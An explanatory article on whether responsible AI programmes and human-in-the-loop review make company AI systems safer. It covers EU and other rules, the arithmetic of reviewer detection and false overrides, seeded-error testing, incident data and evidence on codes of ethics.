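# Do "responsible AI" and "human in the loop" make company AI systems safer? The evidence

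## What do "responsible AI" and "human in the loop" promise?

"Responsible AI" is a common name for the practices by which organisations try to keep their AI systems safe, fair and lawful. A responsible AI programme is the set of principles, policies, committees and checks that one company uses to do this. One of the best-known checks is "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve or decide before an AI output takes effect. Both terms carry a testable promise, usually implicit, that a system makes fewer mistakes or does less harm with these safeguards than without them.

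Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and a loan officer then opens the case and clicks "approve" or "decline". The bank's AI policy contains the sentence "a human makes the final decision".

That sentence can be true of very different banks. At one bank, the officer might see the whole application and have half an hour for a doubtful case, while at another the officer sees only a red or green field and has forty cases to clear in a morning. The officer may be free to depart from the score, may need a manager's signature, or may be formally free but have a target for agreeing with the system. The sentence also leaves open whether officers review every application or only the refusals, whether anyone has told them how often the score is wrong, and what happens to them if they approve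 a loan against the score and it defaults.

### The terms

Under the EU's AI Act, the bank is the deployer, a term that covers any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use (definition as reproduced by the German technology organisation VDE). The provider is whoever built the system, often a software firm that the loan officer has never dealt with. The loan officer is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it.

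Human on the loop is a looser arrangement, in which the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a bank might let its system grant small overdrafts automatically while an analyst watches the approval rate and can switch the system off. The analyst doesn't approve each overdraft, whereas "human in the loop" implies that a person judges every case.

Both arrangements are vulnerable to automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. People with this bias accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. For example, a loan officer may confirm a refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts the score.

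*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. To be a real check on the system, the officer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The bank's sentence implies, at most, that the officer has the means to intervene.

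### What four texts ask for

Companies that write such policies can draw on two EU laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and on two voluntary texts, a framework from the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A bank's credit-scoring system stays in this category even when a loan officer makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a score that merely supports the decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage. In the section on employment, the guidelines also treat a system as making decisions where a human operator formally decides "but significantly relies on the output of the AI system". The duties will apply to credit-scoring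 systems by 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and can leave others to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

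Awareness is a modest demand, which a provider could go some way towards meeting with training material and an on-screen warning. A reviewer who has read the warning may still accept every score. As worded, Article 14 also does not require a human in the loop for most systems. Someone who monitors the system, understands it and can stop it meets much of the list without approving individual outputs. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

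Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. The article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. The Act treats a bank's duty to monitor the system as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

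Article 22 of the older GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble, which ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* reproduces, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision.

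A human can therefore be involved either after an automated decision, if the applicant requests it, or before the decision is made. If a loan officer really makes the decision, it is no longer solely automated and the prohibition no longer applies. This gives the bank a reason to involve a person whether or not that person improves any decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has narrowed this way out in a case about this kind of score. SCHUFA, a German credit information company, supplies banks with scores that predict whether a person will repay. The banks decided whether to grant the loans, but the German court that referred the case reported that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation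 (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, in so far as the banks give it a determining role. The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether national law contained a valid exception. Whether the score counts as an automated decision therefore depends on how much weight the bank gives it, even if the bank issues the refusal. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it with new articles, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

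The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. There is no general legal duty to follow it. The framework divides the work into four functions: "govern" covers policies, roles and responsibilities; "map" covers the setting in which a system operates and the harm it could do there; "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks; and "manage" covers deciding how to deal with them and doing so. Under the framework, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its own process for human oversight. A bank following it would record who reviews loan scores and what their responsibilities are. The bank would also have to consider how to test this arrangement, but it would choose the tests and the acceptable result itself.

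The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Adoption is voluntary, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that it has the required processes and follows them. The standard does not set a maximum error rate for decisions such as a bank's loan approvals and refusals.

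### Statement, activity and outcome

These texts mostly set out what an organisation should have in place or do. A company that calls its AI safe because it complies with them is using statements (a policy exists) and activities (reviews take place) as evidence of a different kind of fact, an outcome (fewer decisions are wrong, or people suffer less harm).

Evidence for a statement is usually a document. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a typical case. Article 26 of the Act requires competent, trained reviewers with authority and support, and in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The chart shows that somebody holds the post, but not whether that person has ever opened a case.

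If the promise is of an activity, the bank could produce a log with the time and the officer's name for each of last month's 1,000 applications. This is better evidence because it rules out an empty post, but it records little about how carefully the officer looked. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A log of such a session could still show that a qualified person reviewed all 82 answers. The workshops were held at a university to gather ideas for better review screens, so they give no rate of missed errors.

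To show that review reduces errors, we need to compare how many of the bank's 1,000 decisions were wrong after review with how many would have been wrong without it. In a made-up example, suppose the AI system gets 100 of the 1,000 applications wrong. The officers correct 20 of those but also change 18 of the 900 correct results into wrong ones. The log shows 1,000 reviews and 38 changes, which makes the officers look alert, but the number of wrong decisions has only fallen from 100 to 98. If they had wrongly changed 25 correct results instead of 18, the log would show 45 changes and look even more impressive, but the number of wrong decisions would have risen to 105.

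Human review can make an AI system's results worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known failures of human oversight that people miss inaccurate outputs and that they introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. The paper therefore judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Reviewers can do this by taking over when the system breaks down, by catching individual errors or, most demandingly, by working with the system so well that the two together do better than either alone. A loan officer who adds nothing on an ordinary day could still be useful when the scoring system fails, and a study of ordinary days would miss that benefit.

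Policies and reviews can still help, since a policy may prompt someone to check a file and catch an error. But a claim that a policy reduces errors needs evidence both that the policy leads to reviews and that the reviews reduce errors. One practitioner in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking it over.

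### What else people want from human review

Catching errors is only one reason to want a person involved. Someone refused a mortgage by a machine may object even if the machine was right. The lawyer Thomas Helbing connects Article 22 with human dignity in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, where he writes that the rule protects people against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, the bank owes the applicant a person's attention whether or not it makes the decision more accurate.

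People also want someone to answer for the decision. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable for anything, whereas human oversight makes it easier to assign liability to somebody who can. They add empathy as a further reason. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of an undiagnosed illness or of younger siblings to care for, and offers a later deadline instead of simply recording the marks. At the bank, the equivalent might be an applicant whose missed payments all date from a stay in hospital that the file does not mention. (Here the reasons run together, since an officer who listens may also reach a more accurate decision.)

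The GDPR also guarantees a route of appeal through its rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A review by someone who can change the result is valuable to an applicant even if it confirms the refusal. Checking whether a bank provides this means finding out whether applicants know they can appeal, how long an answer takes, and whether the reviewer has the power to reverse the decision. A finding that review leaves the number of wrong decisions unchanged does not answer these questions.

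It bears directly on any claim that review makes a system safer. It also bears on Article 14 because, as Corrêa and colleagues note, the article's stated purpose for oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and personal autonomy is not mentioned as an aim.

The other reasons for keeping a human in the loop do not justify every arrangement either. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. If a loan officer must follow the score, the applicant has nobody to appeal to, and the officer takes the blame for a refusal he or she could not have changed.

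## How can a claim that human review reduces harm be tested?

Reviewers can add errors as well as correct them, so a bank has to measure whether review by its loan officers helps. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests of the AI Act's oversight duties will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can cover the officers' training and authority, but EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that just adding a person to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes.

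### Three comparisons

A fair test compares the AI system alone, the person alone, and the AI system with the person reviewing it, all on the same kind of case. At the bank, an analyst could collect the system's decision on each application, the decision of an officer who has not seen the system's score, and the final decision of an officer who has. The analyst would then check all three against the right answer.

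Human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together perform better than the AI alone, or if they perform no worse than the person would without AI (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*).

People reviewing an AI system's output can get better results than they would alone, but worse results than the AI would alone, or the reverse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes an imaginary hospital where the AI system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors, working alone, 80%. Suppose the doctors review the system's diagnoses and 85% of the final diagnoses are correct. That is better than the doctors did alone, but worse than the system would have done without review. If a fault later cuts the system's accuracy to 60% and review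 raises the final figure to 70%, the doctors have improved on the AI, but they would do better working without it. Schlicker and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in one experiment with physicians, as the AI became less reliable.

The article then discusses how often such doctors could tell the system's right diagnoses from its wrong ones. If each diagnosis is a simple yes or no, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, doctor and system will disagree about 26 patients in 100. The system will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about eight. A doctor who always overrules the system therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. To do better than 90%, the doctor has to recognise which disagreements are among those eight.

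The right criterion depends on what the company would otherwise do. A bank that has always relied on loan officers and wants to give them a score should check that their decisions with the score are no worse than their decisions without it. If the bank would otherwise let the system decide by itself, and claims that review makes the system safer, it should compare the reviewed decisions with those of the AI alone. It should choose the criterion before it sees the results, because choosing afterwards would give it two chances to declare success.

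The human-alone figure is easy to neglect once everyone in the office uses the system. Schlicker and colleagues obtained it by asking half of their physicians to classify each heart sound before the AI's recommendation appeared. A bank could do the same with a sample of applications, but it would be measuring today's officers, who may have lost some skill since the system arrived. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. An officer's unaided accuracy after five years with the system could therefore be a lower baseline than the bank's accuracy before it bought the system.

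The right answer can be harder to obtain than any of the three verdicts. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a loan that defaults may still have been a sensible decision at the time. Experienced officers can help by reassessing a sample of files without seeing the score or the decision, but companies rarely publish such data. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) tested its method on a real system that matches records belonging to the same person or organisation, but had no verified answers to check the results against. According to the paper, such systems are typically proprietary and their owners seldom release labelled audit data.

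### The arithmetic of review

With an answer key, three numbers are enough to compare the AI alone with the AI plus reviewer. The AI's error rate is *e*. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong answer.

After review, a wrong decision can have two origins. Either the AI made a mistake and the reviewer missed it, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, or the AI was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they make up the residual error, the share of final decisions that are still wrong:

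residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the residual error would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than they add.

Here are three made-up cases, each with 10,000 decisions:

| AI error rate | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
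|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 500 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |

In the top row, review reduces the number of errors by 110. In the middle row, the reviewers catch just as many of the AI's mistakes but spoil 4% of its correct outputs instead of 2%, and the company would have fewer errors without review. This small difference matters because it applies to the 9,500 correct outputs, whereas the detection rate applies only to the 500 wrong ones.

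In the bottom row, the provider has improved the AI and the reviewers work just as they did in the top row, but their review now raises the number of errors from 100 to 238 instead of reducing it. With a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, review adds more errors than it corrects when the AI's error rate is below about 3.2%.

In practice, the officers' behaviour would probably change. If they notice that the system has improved, they may override it less and so add fewer errors, but they may also check it less. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. A company therefore has to measure the detection rate again after a major update.

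Planning models for human review can leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction* assumes that reviewers always give the correct answer, a deliberate simplification that the paper lists among its limitations. In the formula, this sets the detection rate to 100% and the false override rate to zero, so the residual error is zero however bad the AI is. The assumption may be useful for working out which cases to send to a reviewer, but a company can't use it to test whether sending them is worthwhile.

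### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. It's popular because a company can calculate it from its logs without knowing which outputs are correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, suggests comparing this rate with the AI's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

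It is a bad sign if reviewers never override such a machine over thousands of cases, but an override rate that matches the error rate is weak evidence that they catch its errors. In the top row of the table, the reviewers change 300 wrong outputs and 190 right ones, 490 in total. Their override rate is 4.9%, and the AI's error rate is 5%. Yet the reviewers missed 200 of the 500 errors, and almost four in ten of their overrides were mistakes. A manager comparing only the two rates might wrongly conclude that the reviewers find nearly every error.

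### From errors to harm

The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives an example from automated pill recognition, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a missed error could mean a patient gets the wrong pill.

Suppose that in the bottom row of the table each AI mistake does ten times as much harm as each mistake the reviewers add. Without review, the 100 errors do 1,000 units of harm. With review, the 40 that remain do 400 units and the 198 new ones do 198. Review has more than doubled the number of errors but cut the total harm by 40%, to 598 units. A company that makes this argument should say what the two kinds of error are and how it arrived at the ratio, since a high enough ratio makes almost any review look beneficial.

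Reviewers also cost money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for systems that read fields, such as amounts, from financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that the system has read a field correctly, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the output costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper only if

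*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

If an error costs €100, a review costs €2 and 2% of reviewed fields are still wrong, review saves money when the system is less than 96% likely to be right. If an error costs only €10, the threshold drops to 78%. The paper concludes that a single confidence threshold for all fields is not generally the best policy. It also acknowledges that a realistic model may have to include errors that reviewers introduce, because the company has to measure *r*, the share of reviewed fields that are still wrong.

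### Reviewers as detectors

Two reviewers can have the same detection rate for different reasons. One may be good at recognising mistakes, while the other rejects anything that looks slightly odd. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes distinguishing these reasons with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise.

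In this view, a wrong AI output is the signal. If the loan officer rejects a wrong score, it is a hit, and if the officer accepts it, it is a miss. Rejecting a correct score is a false alarm. Accepting a correct score is called a correct rejection because the officer has rightly rejected the idea that the score is wrong. If every rejection changes the decision, the hit rate is the detection rate and the false alarm rate is the false override rate.

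The theory then describes the officer by sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, the tendency to report an error on a given amount of evidence. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity is *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. For a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, sensitivity is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3.

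A company can change the response bias of its reviewers without changing their sensitivity. Suppose the bank tells its officers to be more suspicious after they miss some errors. They now reject a score on weaker evidence, but they know no more about creditworthiness than before, so their sensitivity stays at 2.3. If their false override rate rises to 4%, the theory predicts a detection rate of about 71%. With an AI error rate of 5%, they would miss 145 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 200, but add 380 new errors instead of 190. The total would be 525 errors, compared with 500 without review.

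Officers more reluctant to override the AI, with a false override rate of 1% and a detection rate of 49%, would leave only about 350 errors. They would be the more useful reviewers even though they would miss about half of the AI's mistakes.

Greater sensitivity lets reviewers catch more errors without raising more false alarms. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, reviewers have to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. At the bank, putting the payslip next to the score could help with the first two.

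Some changes to a system could alter only reviewers' bias toward accepting or rejecting work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that longer records of how an AI reached its answer make overseers reject more correct work, without necessarily making them worse at spotting errors. Its overseers are language models, so the hypothesis still needs testing on people. If a test reports only the detection rate, a shift in bias could look like an improvement.

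Readers who compare studies should check how each one defines a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, the reverse of the usage above. The paper also counts only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's, which can make a large difference. For example, an officer might review 500 wrong scores, 200 of which match mistakes the officer would have made independently. If the officer initially disagrees with the other 300 and keeps the correct view in 240 of them, the officer has resisted bad advice 80% of the time but detected only 48% of all 500 errors. The 200 shared mistakes matter because a wrong decision still harms the customer when the officer would have made the same mistake without the AI.

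Langer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well reviewers detect unfair outputs. The bank must decide, for instance, whether it is unfair to refuse one group more often than another with the same repayment record. Until it does, there are no agreed correct answers to compare the officer's decisions with, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. Some unfairness also shows only across many decisions, so an officer who sees one refusal at a time may be unable to notice that the system refuses one group too often.

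### Seeded errors

The most direct way for a company to measure a detection rate is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. The advantage is that the company knows the right answers from the start. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such tests over time, partly because they also give reviewers practice at checking.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that used planted errors with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. This mark was always wrong, because a list of correct and incorrect answers showed that the exercise deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from an AI system or from a colleague, and measured how far the teachers'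 own marks were from the deserved ones. This design can show whether the AI label affects corrections, but not how often teachers would change a correct mark to a wrong one, since none of them saw a correct mark.

A company needs both figures and enough cases to trust them. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%. If they catch 12 of 20, the rate is also 60%, but the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the reviewers could be poor or rather good. With 400 seeded errors, the margin would still be about five percentage points either way.

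Measuring the false override rate takes more cases because the rate is so small. If the AI gets 5% of outputs wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, review stops helping once reviewers wrongly change about 3.2% of correct outputs. If they wrongly change 2 of 100 correct outputs in a test, the confidence interval is roughly 0.6% to 7%, so the test can't show whether review helps or harms. With 20 wrong changes in 1,000 correct outputs, the interval narrows to about 1.3% to 3.1%, just below the 3.2% threshold.

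Reviewers should take the test under their normal workload, since what they catch depends on how much they can check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model received 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and caught none of the defects without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. With so few drafts, the difference between 32% and 48% could be chance. Human reviewers may respond to time pressure differently, but if a bank gave its officers half an hour per case during the test and two minutes afterwards, the test wouldn't show how much they catch in their normal work.

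The number of seeded errors can also distort the result. In another part of the same study, the AI reviewer checked more when its instructions stated a higher error rate. People may do the same if they notice that mistakes have become common. If the AI's own error rate is 5%, adding 100 seeded errors to 2,000 real cases roughly doubles the number of errors, so spreading them over several months would be safer.

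The planted mistakes should also be about as hard to find as the AI's real ones. A misplaced decimal point that turns a salary of €3,000 into €30,000 is easy to plant and easy to see, and reviewers who catch such errors might still miss subtler ones. Mistakes the system has made in the past are a better source, if the bank has kept them. The bank also needs a reliable way to remove every planted mistake before it affects a customer.

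### Kinds of study

A seeded-error test measures what reviewers do with the mistakes they are given. Other kinds of study look at the company's actual results.

In a randomised trial, a bank picks at random which applications get a review. The two groups otherwise differ only by luck, so a large enough difference in errors can be attributed to the review. By the usual statistical conventions, the bank would need about 5,500 applications in each group to distinguish the 5% and 3.9% error rates in the top row of the table.

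The law may prohibit the bank from running a high-risk system without oversight, even to create a comparison group. If so, the bank can save the AI's decision before the officer sees the application, and later compare both that decision and the final one with the right answer. Because both decisions concern the same applicant, about 3,200 applications would be enough. The comparison works only if the bank would have followed the AI's saved decision without the officer.

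Most randomised experiments on human review take place outside ordinary work. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 48 physicians to see the AI's recommendation either before or after making their own classification. This gives a fair comparison of the two procedures, but every physician went through the four blocks of cases in the same order, with the AI getting worse each time, so the order itself may have affected the results. The participants also worked in a quiet room, without patients or further clinical information, and more than a third were still in training. An experiment like this can show that a failure is possible and suggest why it happens, but it can't measure how often a bank's own officers fail on a busy day.

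Trials also tend to miss slow effects. A trial of a few weeks, for example, would not detect a gradual loss of skill. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes long-term results among the measures of good oversight.

Before-and-after studies are easier to run. The bank counts errors in the year before it introduces review and in the year after. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, review may be the reason, but the provider may have updated the model, or fewer people with complicated finances may have applied. If the bank introduced review in response to an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better even without review. A comparison with branches that had not yet introduced review would help, since a model update or a change in the economy should affect them too.

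Comparisons between firms are attractive for judging whole responsible AI programmes because they can cover many companies and real harm, but companies choose whether to have a programme. Those that do may be larger, with better data and more engineers, and would have made fewer mistakes anyway. They may also use AI for riskier purposes, or have set up the programme after a scandal, which would make programmes appear to be linked to more harm. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but hardly for everything that leads a company to take safety seriously. Such a study can show whether companies with programmes have better or worse records. To show that the programmes made the difference, researchers would need adoption to depend on something closer to chance, such as a rule that applied only to firms above a certain size.

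### Counting incidents

Studies that compare firms need a measure of harm, and public incident databases offer one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that these databases don't all count the same thing. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose definition requires actual harm and which finds cases through media reports. There is also no settled way to count repetition, so one faulty score that affects 1,000 customers could be one incident or 1,000.

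An entry in an incident database can show that a certain kind of failure has happened and sometimes how, which helps a company decide what to test for. It can't show how common the failure is, because the databases don't record the number of decisions in which an incident could have occurred. Suppose Bank A has 12 recorded incidents in two million automated decisions, and Bank B has 3 in 100,000. Bank A has more incidents but a lower rate, 6 per million decisions compared with Bank B's 30.

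Better monitoring can raise the number of known incidents even while harm falls. Suppose a bank's AI system harms 100 customers in a year and the bank finds out about 10 of them. It then sets up a responsible AI programme with a complaints line and regular checks. The following year the system harms 50 customers, and the bank finds out about 30 of them. The number of known incidents has tripled even though harm has halved. This is a realistic worry because the number depends a lot on whether people report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

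Conversely, a company that doesn't look for harm can have a spotless record. For errors that are reasonably common, the bank can avoid both distortions by rechecking a random sample of its decisions. It then knows how many decisions it checked, and the number of errors it finds no longer depends on who complained.

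## Do written principles change what staff decide?

Written principles can reduce harm only if they change what people at the company decide. The most direct test of this comes from software engineering. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing.

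### An experiment with a code of ethics

The researchers recruited 63 undergraduate software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. They all then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

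In one scenario, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not. In a scenario modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 professionals in each group were willing to write software that cheats a test.

There was no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. The researchers also tracked whether the students had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

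The control group had also been told that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested what the text of a code adds to a general statement of good intentions. That comparison is useful to a company that already says it values fairness and is considering whether to publish principles. But participants read the code once, on their own, and it was a professional code that no employer threatened to enforce with sanctions.

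They also only said what they would do. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work, unexpectedly found that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. So a code might affect what people do even if it doesn't change what they say they would do.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. On a question that divides people evenly, the two groups of professionals would have had to differ by almost 20 percentage points to reach statistical significance, and by more after correcting for the 11 scenarios tested. A change of five points would matter to a company whose staff make thousands of such decisions.

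Knowing about a real scandal might influence developers more than written principles do. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers to see parallels between their own decisions and well-known scandals. However, the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

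The study repeated an experiment by Cleek and Leonard (1998), with software developers instead of business students. The earlier experiment had also found no significant effect. Similar experiments with AI principles seem to be rare. In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) examined nine literature reviews on AI governance. They found that few described mechanisms a company could put into practice, and called for empirical tests of the practices researchers recommend.

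### Having a code and enforcing it

There is much more research on corporate codes of ethics, and its results are mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies that found people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

Part of the explanation may be that some companies enforce their codes and others don't. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), an evidence review for the British human resources body CIPD, reports figures from Kish-Gephart and colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 samples, totalling 43,914 people. The effect size was 0.07 for having a code and 0.41 for enforcing it. Barends and colleagues conclude that merely having a code does very little to discourage unethical behaviour, while enforcing it has a moderate effect.

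An earlier meta-analysis is kinder to codes and less certain about enforcement. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, combined 36 studies and measured effects in standard deviations. These are her results for individuals, where a positive number means more ethical answers or behaviour:

| What the studies compared | Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
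|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or no code | Judgments | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 11 |
| Code or no code | Intentions | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 5 |
| Code or no code | Behaviour | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Enforcement or none | Judgments | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.42 | 4 |
| Enforcement or none | Intentions | 0.38 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 3 |

An effect of 0.20 means that the average employee at a company with a code behaves more ethically than about 58% of employees at companies without one. This difference is small, but it is closer to Kish-Gephart and colleagues' figure than it looks, because their effect sizes are correlations and a difference of 0.20 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. Schell-Busey's two estimates for enforcement are about as large as those for having a code, or larger, but neither is statistically significant because they rest on so few studies. *Good apples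 in good barrels*, an article on code enforcement, also cautions that the case for enforcement rests on a limited number of studies.

Most of this evidence can't show that codes cause better behaviour. Of the studies that Schell-Busey combined, 73% didn't randomly assign people to have a code or not, and almost nine in ten relied on what people reported about themselves or their companies. Reports of enforcement are also hard to interpret, because an employee who sees colleagues get away with misconduct will probably report both weak enforcement and bad behaviour, whichever came first.

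Writing a penalty into a code doesn't guarantee that managers will impose it. Barends and colleagues describe experiments by Bellizzi and Hasty (2003) in which sales managers decided how to discipline staff in made-up cases. The managers treated top sellers more leniently than poor ones for the same misconduct, and a company policy that prescribed the punishment didn't remove the difference. An AI policy could fail in the same way if the person who skips a check also delivers products on time.

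Corporate codes mostly concern misconduct such as fraud, bribery and theft, where people often know they are doing wrong. An AI policy also has to deal with mistakes that nobody has noticed. The threat of punishment may persuade a loan officer to open every file, but it won't help the officer recognise a wrong score.

### Decoupling

A company can adopt principles without changing how its staff work, which sociologists call decoupling. In the classic account, a 1977 article called *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. Doing so gains them legitimacy, even if the structures don't help with the daily work. Meyer and Rowan said managers then inspect the work less closely and keep goals vague, so that the structures and the work don't interfere with each other.

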